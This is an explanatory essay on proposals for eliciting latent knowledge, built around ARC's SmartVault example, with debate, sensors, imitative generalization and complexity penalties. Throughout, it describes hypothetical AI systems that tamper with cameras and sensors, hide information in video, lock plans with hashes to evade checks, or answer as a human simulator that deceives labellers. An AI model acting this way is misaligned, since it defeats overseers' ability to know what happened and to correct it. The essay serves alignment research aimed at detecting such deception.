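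For ELK, the more important requirement is that the prover can split its argument into subclaims it can solve. A predictor might recognise a compromised camera from many weak cues, as a person recognises a face, and have no subclaims that anyone could check. Its true claim would then be rejected. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this kind of loss for unstable arguments, because the protocol can't tell the true ones from the false ones, and describe this as erring on the side of safety. In the SmartVault, whether it is safe would depend on what the prover must show. If it must show that a plan leaves the diamond in place, the owner rejects any plan the prover can't explain, including some good ones. But if it must show that a theft took place, a theft it can't explain goes unreported.

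In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) discuss this kind of knowledge directly. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs, from the UK AI Security Institute, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and they list the objections that could defeat the case. One is that turning latent knowledge acquired through heuristics into deductive arguments might require very large argument trees, so training might take too long to reach honest play. This is close to ARC's point about the resources required, and it comes from people who hope that debate will work. Another is that some truths may be knowable only through heuristics learned from many examples, in which case debate could not reach them however many resources were used. They suspect this is especially likely in AI research,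 where people may find it hard to defend their taste and plans deductively.

They are more worried that debate could make a false claim look well supported. A debater might define a word differently in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only one subclaim wouldn't notice. In the vault example, "the diamond" could mean the original stone in one part of the argument and whatever is on the pedestal in another. Some forms of debate prevent this by allowing cross-examination, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

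Buhl and colleagues report some evidence that debate makes judges more accurate when the debaters have information that the judges lack, but this benefit hasn't carried over to setups with little or no difference in information. Debate might therefore help with ELK, because a predictor would know a great deal that its judges don't. But a debater who has read a document can quote it to the judge, and there may be nothing to quote when the knowledge is a pattern learned over millions of examples.

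Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can currently make a strong case for safety along these lines. Such a case also needs evidence that the debaters aren't holding back, for example by never trying good counterarguments that they don't want humans to know about. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to get this evidence.

### Simulated worlds and hidden inputs

Developers could also get correct labels from simulations. In a simulated vault, the program records where the diamond is, so they can label every case correctly, including tampering that no human could detect from the footage. They would train the reporter on a wide range of simulations and hope that it stays honest in the real world.

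The Alignment Research Center (ARC) objected that this needs a wide range of extremely realistic simulations. A predictor trained only on crude simulations would do worse than a competitor trained on the real world. If developers trained it on both, the reporter might translate honestly in simulation and simulate a human everywhere else. ARC thought that simulations realistic enough to prevent this would be prohibitively difficult to build, and saw no clear reason why progress in machine learning would make them easier. Developers could train a network to act as the simulator, but they would then have no explicit record of where the diamond is. To find out, they would have to elicit what the simulator knows, which would require solving ELK.

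Some entrants in the contest suggested hiding random parts of the input. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a painted screen, and the screen later rips. If the frames showing the rip are hidden, the human simulator has to infer whether the labeller saw a rip in order to predict the label, while the direct translator only needs information about what happened to the diamond.

ARC's counterexample is a human simulator that estimates what the hidden frames contain and gives whichever answer is most likely to match the label. Because developers include only cases where the labeller was confident, it can ignore any version of the hidden frames that would have left the labeller unsure. Reasoning about hidden frames is harder than watching them, but any predictor that works with incomplete input also has to reason about what it can't see. If the original human simulator was much simpler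 and faster than the direct translator, this one can be too.

### Extra sensors and new experiments

The remaining proposals try to reveal the tampering itself. *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano's post for the Alignment Research Center, restates ideas from Davidad, Rohin Shah, Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell. He sees two hopes behind them. If the AI tampers with one sensor, another sensor or an experiment might expose it, and hidden tampering might resemble tampering that people can see. Christiano claims only that these hopes could fail. He doesn't estimate how likely that is, and he doubts that anyone expected the proposals to survive every counterexample.

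The simplest proposal is for developers to install extra cameras, microphones or seismographs and show their readings to the labellers, without asking the predictor to forecast them. The labellers then catch some tampering they would otherwise have missed. In the counterexample, the reporter predicts the readings of all the sensors and answers as a person who had seen them all would. This may take little more work than simulating a person who saw one camera, especially if the AI can detect the extra sensors or guess from the developers' past behaviour where they put them. Developers could keep such clues out of the training data, but the AI doesn't need to know exactly which sensors exist. If it is unsure whether a sensor exists, it can predict what that sensor would show and simulate a person seeing the result.

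Developers could go further and predict the readings of sensors they never built. They would install random kinds of sensors in random places and train a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description. They could then describe hundreds of imaginary sensors and show the labellers all the predicted readings. Shah suggested this idea along with a counterexample.

One problem is that every description in the training data belongs to a real sensor. If the AI can tell that there is no microphone behind the pedestal, it may infer from a description of one that somebody has typed something odd into the dataset. It might then predict what would follow from that, instead of what the microphone would have recorded. This may be the more natural behaviour for a model that understands the world well, since the intended answer requires reasoning about a situation the model knows to be false.

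The other problem is that some tampering might fool every possible sensor. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives the example of an army of tiny machines that takes apart the objects in the room and replaces them with copies that look the same from outside. If someone broke an egg, the machines could make the sound of a cracking shell and quickly produce a yolk. An AI might also use a less exotic method, such as searching for sensors and tampering with each one it found. If it would have tampered with the imaginary microphone too, a false reading is arguably the correct prediction. Making sensors harder to tamper with doesn't solve this problem, because ARC is interested in the case where nobody can prevent the tampering.

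Experiments have the advantage that people can run them afterwards. If someone believes that the diamond is safe, a second AI could look for an experiment to prove them wrong, such as building an X-ray machine that shows the room is empty. But if the first AI has tampered with whatever records the result, and no sequence of actions would repair it, the X-ray will show a diamond. The first AI might also have interfered with the means of carrying out the experiment, or with the people involved.

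A builder could reply that the AI needs working sensors and actuators for its own purposes, so people can use those. This fails if the AI has built itself other tools or made copies of itself elsewhere. The AI could also hide the information it needs in the fine detail of an innocent-looking video, so the sensor stays useful to it but misleads people. In some situations, it might have reason to tamper even if doing so reduced its own ability to act.

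An AI that looks for alarming experiments might also create the problem it is supposed to find. If it can hack the camera in any situation and then show that the camera has been hacked, we learn nothing from its demonstration about the original situation. Restricting it to experiments simple enough for people to understand would help, but people would then rely on simple experiments to expose the work of a very powerful manipulator.

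Revealing old tampering may take fewer steps than carrying out new tampering. If so, developers could treat a situation as suspicious when a short sequence of actions leads to visible evidence of tampering. Suppose that tampering for 10*N* + 100 steps takes *N* steps to expose. A simple attempt takes 200 steps and can be exposed in 10, so developers could easily detect it. But if the AI spends 3,100 steps tampering, exposing it takes 300, which is longer than a new simple attempt would take, so the vault looks safer than one the AI never touched.

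The last proposal is to compare plans. An AI that puts a false picture on the camera has to specify the picture. A slightly different plan might specify an impossible one, such as a diamond floating in mid-air, and anyone could then see that something was wrong with the camera. So people might reject a plan that looks harmless because it closely resembles one that would visibly tamper with the camera, even if they understand neither plan. They could also interrupt a plan partway, when an experiment would still show that something was about to go wrong.

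This fails if small changes to the plan prevent the tampering. As an extreme example, the AI's first action could be to install a device that stores a hash, a short code computed from its next 50,000 actions. The device cuts power to the AI's motors unless the actions it takes match the code. Changing action 34,279 might otherwise have produced the floating diamond, but now it stops the AI and no tampering happens. A chaotic environment could have a similar effect if a change at step 17 alters which actions are possible at step 140. Visible and hidden tampering might then be similar only in an abstract sense that the AI can recognise but people can't. If developers reject every plan that resembles visible tampering, plans that tamper in this brittle way may still get through.

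## Imitative generalization and the imitation of idealised humans

AI assistants can teach people only what people can learn by doing science, and gradient descent may learn more than that with the same amount of computation. Imitative generalization tries to close this gap by using gradient descent to search for a hypothesis that people can use to make predictions, instead of a network that makes the predictions itself. People could then also use the hypothesis to answer questions. *Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) proposed the method, and *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explained a simplified version.

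Christiano starts with forecasting, where *D* is a set of past questions *x* with known answers *y*, and *D*\* is a set of questions about the coming years. The usual approach is to fit a network to *D* and run it on *D*\*. Many networks fit *D*, and training may find the one with the smallest weights or the one that is easiest to reach by gradient descent. These properties have little to do with what a sensible person would conclude from *D*.

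If *D* were small, he could hire someone to study it and answer a random sample of questions from *D*\*, then train a network to predict their answers to the rest. The network would only have to imitate a person on questions from the same distribution as its training questions. The person would do the harder work of applying what they learned from *D* to *D*\*.

Nobody can study billions of examples, so the person gets a hypothesis *z* instead, which at first is a few pages of background material. The search looks for the *z* that maximizes

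log *P*_H(*z*) + Σ log *P*_H(*y* | *x*, *z*), summed over all (*x*, *y*) in *D*

where *P*_H is the human's judgement. The first term measures how plausible *z* seems before looking at the data. The second measures how much probability a person who takes *z* as true would give to the answers that turned out to be correct. The procedure goes like this:

1. People judge how plausible various hypotheses are, and how likely various answers are if a given hypothesis is true. Developers train networks to imitate both kinds of judgement.
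2. They use these networks to search for the best *z*, collecting new human judgements as the search moves on.
3. People take the winning *z* and use it to answer a sample of questions from *D*\*.
4. Developers train a final network to imitate those answers.

No one has to think about more than one example at a time. *z* can also include uncertainty, for instance a range for how many people each infected person infects. Barnes notes that, with a suitable version of the first term, the result is the same as if the person had done a correct Bayesian update on all of *D*.

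### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates the method with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled set is standing on snow, but some in the new set are on grass. A network could learn that a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog, or that any picture with a lot of white pixels in the bottom half shows a husky. Both rules fit the labelled photographs, and nothing about the network's architecture clearly favours the first, though a person would find the second absurd.

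Some made-up numbers show how the objective uses this. Suppose there are 1,000 labelled photographs and the only question is whether each shows a husky. The third row is for the case where people find the white-pixel rule slightly easier to apply.

| Hypothesis *z* | Prior probability | Probability given to each correct label | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf-like dog | 1 in 100 | 95% | −4.6 | −51.3 | −55.9 |
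| White pixels | 1 in 1,000,000 | 95% | −13.8 | −51.3 | −65.1 |
| White pixels, easier to apply | 1 in 1,000,000 | 96% | −13.8 | −40.8 | −54.6 |

When the two rules fit the data equally well, the human prior favors the sensible one. But if the other rule is just one percentage point more accurate over only 1,000 photographs, the result reverses. The prior's influence relative to the data shrinks as the dataset grows.

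This method is useful when the pattern is too complicated for people to learn from examples. It isn't needed for identifying dog breeds, since the labellers could look through the photographs themselves or use a guide to breeds.

Even then, the final network only imitates human answers. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in a comment on *Learning the prior* that a network trained on *N* human answers might give a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10*N*) on each question. It would have about a 10% chance of doing so during training, and about a 63% chance of doing so at least once over the next 10*N* questions. Christiano agreed that the method only guarantees good answers on average. Rare failures would need a separate solution, but he thought that without something like this method, overseers wouldn't know enough to tell good behaviour from bad.

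### Hypotheses too large to read

A few pages can't hold everything a large network learns, so Christiano suggested that *z* could be more like a library that people consult through debate or amplification. In a debate, two AIs would argue about what to predict if everything in the library were true, quoting short passages to a judge who had read almost none of it.

The library might be trillions of words long, so he proposed having another network produce any part of it on request instead of ever writing it out. He doubted this would work for one long text and preferred a tree in which each object is described in terms of slightly simpler ones, until the descriptions are simple enough for a person to read. The search would then run over a compact code that determines the whole tree.

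Judging whether a library is plausible is harder than looking things up in it. Two chapters might each look reasonable but contradict each other, so a judge can't rate the chapters separately and add up the results. The method therefore needs debate or amplification to produce sound judgements about the whole of *z* as well as correct answers to questions.

In later comments on the post, Christiano became less optimistic about this kind of compression. A network's weights are already a condensed record of the training data, so *z* only has to compete with the weights, and he expected it to be about the same size. But then *z* might have to look a lot like the weights, and he worried that this made the method "in some sense just a reframing of the original problem".

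Barnes considers a version in which *z* actually contains a network, along with notes on what its parts do, such as that neuron 327 detects dog ears. People would run the network and use the notes to interpret it, so they wouldn't have to put everything into words. Someone who couldn't see would need an enormously long text to classify a photograph pixel by pixel, but could do it easily with circuits labelled "floppy ears" and "fluffy coat".

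Wrong notes can fit the training photographs just as well as right ones, for example by labelling the snow detector "husky detector". The first term in the objective is supposed to prevent this, because a person could see that the so-called husky detector fires without any input from the ears, tail or coat. That check is easy for huskies, but Barnes says it's unclear what notes would let people use everything a network knows, or judge whether its computation is plausible. A network with notes is much like ELK's predictor with a reporter attached, and the developers still need a way to tell the right notes from the wrong ones.

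### The best hypothesis may have no diamonds in it

Christiano and colleagues assume all the technical problems can be solved and ask whether the method would then protect the diamond. In the SmartVault, *x* is the early footage and a plan, *y* is the later footage, and *z* is a change to the human's Bayes net. The search uses about as much computation as training the predictor and returns the best change it finds. A person with AI assistants then uses the improved net to operate the vault and label the results.

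If this worked, it would defeat the counterexample to AI assistants, because labels from someone with this net would reveal the mistakes of a reporter limited to what people can learn by doing science.

Ideally, *z* would add facts about transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. But the data are all footage, so the second term rewards a hypothesis only for predicting footage. The net that does this best may have no node for diamonds, in which case its user could predict every pixel without knowing whether anyone had stolen the diamond.

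The search could also keep the familiar names but change what they mean. For example, "diamond" might stand for whatever makes the camera show a diamond. The user would confidently call the vault safe while a thief carried away the real diamond. Christiano and colleagues consider this just as bad as losing the node, or worse if nobody notices.

A builder could ask people to give a very low prior to any hypothesis without diamonds in it. That helps if keeping the concept doesn't reduce accuracy, as would be the case if good predictors share our concepts anyway. But if it reduces accuracy slightly on every example, a large enough dataset will outweigh any fixed penalty, as it did with the huskies. Developers could forbid hypotheses without diamonds outright, but their predictions would then be worse than those of a competitor who didn't. A hypothesis could also satisfy the ban by keeping the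 word "diamond" and changing its meaning.

Another option is to use gradient descent only for narrow subjects such as transistors, and let people fit the results into their own understanding of the world. Christiano and colleagues don't pursue this because they want a solution that works even if broad, incomprehensible models turn out to be far more useful.

Christiano and colleagues don't think the counterexample makes the problem hopeless, because people would at least have the new net to study. They compare this to aliens handing us the code of the simulation we live in. It might have taken us tens of thousands of years to discover the code ourselves, but perhaps only a few years to work out which parts of it correspond to everyday things. The right correspondence might "click into place", and if people could recognise it, developers might be able to turn the way people recognise it into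 a training loss for the reporter. But Christiano and colleagues want a description of how people would do this for any net, and they don't have one. Without it, developers are back to labelling examples and hoping that they don't get a human simulator.

This is roughly how Christiano came to work on ontology mismatch. He worried that gradient descent might produce a capable agent with its own goals, and imitative generalization seemed like a way to learn what such an agent knows without creating it. In one of the report's examples, developers want an AI's skill at baking delicious cakes without getting an AI that stages a coup to get higher ratings. They search for instructions that would let assisted humans bake equally good cakes. The best instructions might be "Run this physics simulation, it's great", but humans following them still wouldn't know whether the people in the simulated future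 are alive. The plan therefore includes solving ELK as a separate step.

### Getting an honest answer out of a dishonest reporter

Imitative generalization might still be useful when combined with regularizers. Christiano and colleagues discuss penalizing reporters that are slow, that give inconsistent answers, or that depend on variables the predictor computes late. None of these penalties reliably selects the direct translator, but they might force a bad reporter to do honest translation as part of its computation. For example, a reporter might track the diamond through the predictor's latent state, but stop and answer "safe" as soon as it can predict that a human will believe the diamond is safe. Apart from this shortcut, which saves time but makes the answer unreliable, the reporter is what the developers wanted.

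If the developers knew about the shortcut, they could supply it, train only the remaining part, and remove the shortcut afterwards. Usually they won't know, because the best shortcuts depend on the details of the predictor and the data. So they ask a person with AI assistants to do the reporter's task of answering the training questions correctly while keeping the penalties low. Imitative generalization searches for the information that helps this person score best. If the regularizers work as intended, that information includes the direct translator along with any useful shortcuts. The developers then ask the same person to ignore the score and use the information to answer truthfully.

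This depends on the regularizers making honest translation part of the best strategy. Christiano and colleagues think someone could plausibly improve the regularizers enough to achieve this, but put the chance below 50%. They would consider it a big step even if honesty were only part of the best strategy, because finding any task for which direct translation is useful may be the hardest part.

The search also has to be at least as good as ordinary gradient descent at finding ways to win the game. The human prior should help, but the search has to present every trick in a form that people can use, which could take more resources than building the same trick into a network. People also have to be able to tell the translator from the shortcuts. If the translator is an opaque block of numbers with a label attached, they have the same problem as with a "diamond" node whose meaning has changed.

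Christiano and colleagues have a similar hope for predictors that contain other models. A large model that consults a smaller one must contain it, so the smaller one should be simpler to specify. If assisted humans could use the smaller model as effectively as the large one does, the search might find the smaller model directly, and developers could then try to elicit its knowledge.

### A series of better evaluators

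A builder might try to make the human simulator harmless by having it simulate a better human. Let *H*(1) be the judgement of someone who has only seen the footage, *H*(2) the judgement of the same person with more time and better assistants, and so on. Suppose the errors disappear as the series goes on, but developers can only collect labels from *H*(1) to *H*(10). They train a reporter on all of these labels and hope it will extrapolate to the limit of the series, which is the truth.

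The breaker only needs a reporter that simulates *H*(*M*) for some fixed *M*, such as 12. If the labels include only cases where the evaluators were confident and correct, this reporter matches every one of them. It fails on any tampering that only *H*(13) would notice. Training doesn't favor a reporter further along the series, because simulating a better evaluator takes more computation and doesn't improve the fit. It also doesn't favor direct translation, which may take more computation than simulating *H*(12) if the predictor is large enough.

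Developers could tag each label with its place in the series, train the reporter to predict what *H*(*n*) would answer, and then ask for *n* = 1,000,000. Tagging helps with mistakes, because a label that *H*(3) got wrong is still a correct record of what *H*(3) would answer. But the training labels stop at *n* = 10, so they can't distinguish a reporter that continues the series properly from one that simulates *H*(*n*) up to *n* = 12 and *H*(12) for every higher number. Even a reporter that continued the series would be honest only if the evaluators' answers approach the truth as *n* grows, which nobody has shown.

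### Making the predictor think through a human

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, proposed making honest translation useful for prediction. His design includes a frozen simulation of the human who labels the training data, and the predictor has to do part of its computation there. Suppose a forecast takes 300 steps. The AI runs for 100 steps, and then an *encoder* writes its intermediate results into the simulated human's Bayes net. The simulated human thinks for 100 steps, a *decoder* passes the results back, and the AI finishes the forecast. The encoder then writes the AI's conclusions into the simulated human, and the reporter reads the answer from there.

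An encoder that passed on only what a human would infer from the footage would waste the middle 100 steps and make the forecasts worse. The encoder might translate honestly in the middle and dishonestly at the end, so Turner randomizes the timing to stop it from distinguishing the two. After training, developers can skip the human's turn, so the finished predictor shouldn't be much slower.

Evan Hubinger found a counterexample in which the encoder could show the simulated human what a large number of imaginary cameras would record. This would help with the forecast and produce correct answers throughout training, but it would fail whenever the tampering would have fooled the imaginary cameras too. The proposal to predict the readings of imaginary sensors fails in the same way. Turner accepted the counterexample and thought it 90% likely that every simple design has a counterexample.

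The design also has the scaling problem. Once the predictor is so large that translating takes more computation than simulating the labeller, an encoder could simulate the labeller instead, write the expected answers into the simulated human's net, and use the rest of the net as scratch space for the AI's own calculations.

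## Penalising complex reporters

Neither better labels nor imitative generalization reliably separates the two reporters, so Christiano and colleagues also try to tell them apart by how they are built, most obviously by size. A direct translator works like a dictionary, so it should be smaller than a human simulator as long as the predictor isn't too large. Developers could then favour the translator by penalising complexity.

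They would train the reporter to minimise

question-answering loss + λ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Christiano and colleagues use the sum of squares as a simple stand-in for complexity. They think other standard choices, such as stopping training early, would fail in the same way. Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so the smaller one wins for any positive λ, unless λ is so large that training prefers an even smaller reporter that gets some questions wrong.

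Developers could give the translator an advantage by training a separate reporter for each kind of question, or even for one precise question. A translator that only reports whether the diamond is on the pedestal needs just a few dictionary entries, while a human simulator still needs most of the human's model to answer well. One trustworthy answer would be useful, because developers could then require a general reporter to agree with it.

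The table below uses made-up sizes. The human's model takes 1,000,000 bits and has 1,000 concepts, 10 of which matter for the question about the diamond.

| Bits to translate one concept | Translator for all questions | Translator for one question | Human simulator for either | Smaller reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | Translator in both cases |
| 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | Simulator for all questions, translator for one |
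| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Simulator in both cases |

Lower rows of the table correspond to larger predictors, whose concepts are further from human ones. Training on a single question lets each concept become 100 times harder to translate before the penalty favours the human simulator. That might be enough in practice, but the breaker can choose a predictor so large that it isn't. The table also favours the translator, since a simulator for one question could probably leave out parts of the human's model that never affect the answer.

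### Using the reporter to describe the predictor

A translator depends on details of the predictor that a human simulator ignores. If it finds the diamond by comparing two particular nodes, it will give gibberish answers when attached to a predictor that uses those nodes for something else. The human simulator only reads the nodes for the footage and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest adding another term to the complexity penalty:

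log(number of predictors that the reporter works with)

A reporter "works with" a predictor if its answers look plausible to a human who sees the predicted footage.

The logarithm converts the number of predictors into a number of bits. A predictor that takes *P* bits to specify is one of 2^*P* possibilities. If the reporter works with only 2^*M* of them, anyone who has the reporter can specify the predictor with *M* bits. Describing both models together therefore takes *M* bits plus the bits needed to specify the reporter. A translator may take more bits to specify than a human simulator, but it relates the predictor to a human model that we already know, so it also gives us a lot of information about the predictor. Because its parameters both translate and help specify the predictor, the total might be lower.

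Nobody can count the compatible predictors, so the proposed algorithm estimates how hard it is to find one:

1. Have a predictor forecast some footage, ask the reporter questions about it, and measure how bad a human thinks the answers are. Add the sum of the squares of the predictor's parameters, and call the total *L*.
2. Keep the reporter fixed and use gradient descent, starting from the real predictor, to find an alternative predictor with the lowest *L*.
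3. Set the reporter's penalty to *L*(real predictor) − *L*(alternative predictor) + ‖θ‖².

The difference is large if a much simpler predictor would work with the same reporter, and small if simplifying the predictor makes the answers implausible.

The estimate can go wrong in two ways. A reporter might learn to make the search in step 2 difficult, which would lower its penalty without making it more specific to the real predictor. Christiano and colleagues would reduce this risk by measuring how much the reporter helps to compress each step of the predictor's training, instead of only the final result. The search might also find a predictor that predicts with certainty that nothing interesting will ever happen, since almost any reporter can describe an uneventful world plausibly. To rule that out, the algorithm would have to check whether the reporter gives events reasonable probabilities.

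### The reporter that checks its predictor

There is a counterexample even if the count is perfect. The breaker takes a human simulator and adds a stored description of the real predictor. Before each answer, this reporter checks one randomly chosen detail of the predictor it is attached to against the description. If they match, it answers as a human would, and otherwise it gives a nonsensical answer. Each check takes very little computation, but over many questions the checks detect any other predictor. The reporter therefore works with exactly one predictor, so the logarithm of the count is zero.

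Whether this reporter beats the translator depends on how many bits the stored description takes. Here are the totals for two predictors, again with made-up sizes:

| Predictor | Reporter | Bits for the reporter | Bits still needed for the predictor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated (1,000,000 bits) | Human simulator | 10,000 | 999,000 | 1,009,000 |
| | Direct translator | 50,000 | 955,000 | 1,005,000 |
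| | Spot-checking simulator | 1,010,000 | 0 | 1,010,000 |
| Simple (2,000 bits) | Human simulator | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| | Direct translator | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| | Spot-checking simulator | 12,000 | 0 | 12,000 |

With the complicated predictor, the translator has the lower total penalty, because the spot-checking reporter saves a million bits on the predictor only by storing a million bits itself. Christiano and colleagues say that the two penalties must have equal weight, apparently because unequal weights could favour the spot-checking reporter. For example, doubling the weight on the predictor's bits would raise the translator's total to 1,960,000 and leave the spot-checking reporter's at 1,010,000.

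With the simple predictor, the translator can save at most 2,000 bits, but it takes 40,000 more bits than the human simulator. A predictor can be this simple to describe and still be enormous if it applies the same few rules over and over, as in the Game of Life or a low-level model of physics. Translating the patterns that people care about could then take far more bits than the predictor itself.

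Two entries to ARC's 2022 contest proposed also penalising a reporter if somebody could easily convert it into one that works with many predictors. ARC answered that a scrambled version of the spot-checking reporter would be too hard to convert.

A real predictor would need to know more than a few laws. It would also need to know what is likely to be in the world to begin with, including people, so its description must cover everything it knows about human psychology. That could take a great many bits, and a translator might offset its extra complexity by accounting for some of them. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this helps, because a human simulator also fully determines how a person answers questions, and so accounts for the human part of the predictor just as well. If each reporter saved 300,000 bits on human psychology, the gap between them would stay the same, and the translator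 would have to offset its extra complexity with savings on the rest of the predictor. They think the objection fails but say the question "isn't completely settled".

### Two heads on one world model

A human simulator that reuses the predictor's model of people can be far smaller than assumed in the tables, because it only has to specify where in that model to read the answer a person would put in the training set. Christiano considered this case in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). For illustration, he supposed that the model of the world takes a trillion bits, and that translating takes another 10,000 bits while simulating a human takes only 1,000.

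A translator might be able to reuse the model of people too, since that model includes how they use words. Hubinger, in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), thought it very plausible that this would remove the human simulator's advantage, but he described two cases where it might not. The predictor might model people as collections of neurons, which would make the meanings of words hard to extract. Or it might model how people turn what they know into words, including the mistakes they make, and a translator that reused this process would repeat those mistakes.

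Christiano's proposal was to make the translator "pay for itself" by using it to specify the people. His model has two *heads*, separate parts that each produce an answer from the same model of the world. One head translates and the other predicts what a human would say. As *Understanding the two-head strategy for teaching ML* (2022) notes, the algorithm is similar to the one for counting compatible predictors. Christiano imagines choosing the parameters in two stages:

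1. Choose both heads and part of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions.
2. Choose the rest of the world model at random, repeating this stage until the two heads agree on the training questions.

Training then looks for the parameters that this procedure was most likely to have used to produce the training answers.

Requiring agreement saves bits because it rules out most of the people that stage 2 could have produced. If only one in 2^10,000 of them would use words correctly, the requirement saves 10,000 bits. Stage 1 then takes *N*/2 + 11,000 bits and stage 2 takes *N*/2 − 10,000, for a total of *N* + 1,000, the same as for a human simulator alone.

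Christiano didn't expect to do better than a tie. The heads can always agree if one copies the other, so the saving can't exceed the complexity of the translating head. It could also be smaller. If one in 2^4,000 of the random people used words correctly, the total would be *N* + 7,000 and the human simulator would win.

For a neural network, he replaced the random choices with squared distances between parameters. Let θ₀ be the starting parameters, θ₁ the parameters after stage 1, and θ₂ the finished model. *L*(θ₂) is now the log probability that the model gives to the training answers, *C*(θ) is the average disagreement between the heads, and μ is a large constant. Apart from constants, training maximises

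*L*(θ₂) − ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖² − ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖² − μ*C*(θ₂) − log ∫ exp(−‖θ − θ₁‖² − μ*C*(θ)) dθ

The integral adds up all the ways of completing the model from θ₁. It is small when few of them make the heads agree, so subtracting its logarithm adds a large amount to the score. Computing it would normally take a separate optimization for every θ₁. Christiano hoped to update both sets of parameters together, because the best completions change slowly as θ₁ changes.

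In the comments on the post, he doubted that this exact formula would work. Changing a parameter by 1 in a single stage adds 1 to the penalty, but changing it by ½ in each stage adds ¼ + ¼ = ½. Training would therefore tend to split every change evenly between the stages, while his argument about bits assumes that the split makes no difference. Hubinger called this the *bit-splitting* problem and suggested a network that can grow, with a penalty proportional to its size.

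### Breaking the tie

Christiano next proposed collecting labels in two ways. In the simple process, a person just answers the questions. The complex process also uses camera footage, several people's answers and help from AI systems, so it can catch some of that person's mistakes. The two heads must agree on a small dataset where the simple process is right, and the first head must also fit a larger dataset that includes some of the mistakes the complex process corrected. Developers would use the first head's answers.

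Christiano supposes that simulating the complex process takes 2,000 bits. Each head could then be a translator or a simulator of either process, with these total costs:

| First head | Second head: translator | Second head: simple simulator | Second head: complex simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | *N* + 10,000 | *N* + 1,000 | *N* + 2,000 |
| Simple simulator | Doesn't fit the data | Doesn't fit the data | Doesn't fit the data |
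| Complex simulator | *N* + 2,000 | More than *N* + 1,000, if the heads agree often enough by chance | *N* + 2,000 |

The simplest model that fits the data uses a translator as its first head, which is what developers want. Christiano called the assumptions behind these figures "somewhat-heroic". The complex process has to be harder to simulate than the simple one, for instance because a model can't easily predict AI assistants as large as itself. The small dataset also has to be varied enough to determine nearly everything about how people use words.

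### Hubinger's attacks

Hubinger, who worked on these ideas with Christiano, looked for bad models that would get a lower total. His main observation was that a model's heads can agree or disagree for any reason, so requiring them to agree can enforce conditions that have nothing to do with translation.

For example, a bad model might have heads that agree only if its world model contains no contradictions. This saves bits on the world model. A model with a translator can use the same condition, but if the absence of contradictions already determines something about how people use words, requiring the translator to match their usage saves fewer bits. The translator may then take more bits to specify than it saves. Hubinger called this the *composition* problem. He suggested imposing the conditions in several rounds, so that the translator also benefits from the earlier conditions, but he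 hadn't worked out whether this would be enough.

*Dataset conditioning* is a more damaging attack. A bad model's heads might agree only if its world model can predict one part of each training input from another part. This condition could determine most of the world model, including how people use words, and leave the translator with nothing to save. The attack works because the heads are compared on the training data, so Hubinger proposed comparing them on every possible input. A bad model would then need to recognise real inputs, which might take almost as many bits as a whole world model. But digital signatures could identify some real inputs using few bits. To prevent this, the search for disagreements would have to avoid using the training data, and Hubinger thought that might make the method impossible to implement.

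Comparing the heads on every input creates a different problem, because people can't understand every situation and an honest translator should disagree with them when they are wrong. The heads should have to agree only on questions that people ought to understand, and the model needs a test for which questions those are. Hubinger had no satisfactory test, though he suspected that a simple one exists. Even with a test, stage 2 could fill the world with people who understand nothing, so that the heads never had to agree. Such people take few bits to specify, so the requirement rules out very little and saves very little. Hubinger named this the *rocks for brains* problem and considered it basically fatal to his version, as dataset conditioning was to Christiano's. He suggested requiring agreement only on "basic" facts about the world, if someone could define them without referring to what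 people understand.

Stage 2 could also produce people who steer the world away from complicated events. If nobody ever chooses to live for a million years, the model doesn't have to specify how someone that old would answer questions. Christiano had already proposed holding the translating head fixed while training reduces the disagreement, so that making the world simpler would bring no benefit. Hubinger's version of this gives the intended model a factor-of-two advantage, but some ways of avoiding events might save enough to outweigh that advantage.

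### Letting consistency fill in the reporter

Christiano and colleagues later generalised the two-headed method to handle predictors that are simple to describe. The translator can't make the description of such a predictor much shorter, but developers might be able to shorten the translator itself. They would train only part of the reporter and use a search to fill in the rest with whatever makes the answers consistent with what people already believe. They would score the trained part by how well the completed reporter answers questions.

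If the predictor represents the world as quarks, for instance, the trained part wouldn't have to store which arrangements of quarks are diamonds. It could specify that a diamond is an arrangement that is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the earth's mantle, and the search would look for an arrangement that fits. A few facts might be enough to identify diamonds, and the other facts people know about them would help confirm that the search had found the right thing. A human simulator has to store all of those facts, so the translator might now be shorter. Christiano and colleagues think that combining this with the penalty on compatible predictors could plausibly give the predictor and translator a shorter combined description than the predictor and a human simulator.

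But a human simulator also gives consistent answers, so the search might find one. To prevent this, the trained part has to describe, in few bits, either a set of possible reporters that excludes human simulators or a penalty that disfavours them. Gradient descent could look for such a description, so researchers wouldn't have to design it. Christiano and colleagues would try this if they had no better solution, but they don't know whether a suitable description exists.

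## Penalising slow reporters

A penalty on complexity favours the human simulator when the predictor is large enough, so Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising the time a reporter takes to answer. The human simulator has to do inference in the human's whole Bayes net to answer even one question. The direct translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred and convert it into human terms, which sounds like much less work.

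Inference is the part of using a Bayes net that takes the most computation. A model can easily generate a possible history by starting with the nodes that depend on nothing else and following the arrows, picking a value for each node in turn. Inferring what caused the footage is much harder, because many histories could have produced the same footage and the model has to find the likely ones. The predictor already does this inference to make its forecast, but only the translator reuses the results.

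Developers would train the reporter to minimise

question-answering loss + λ*T*

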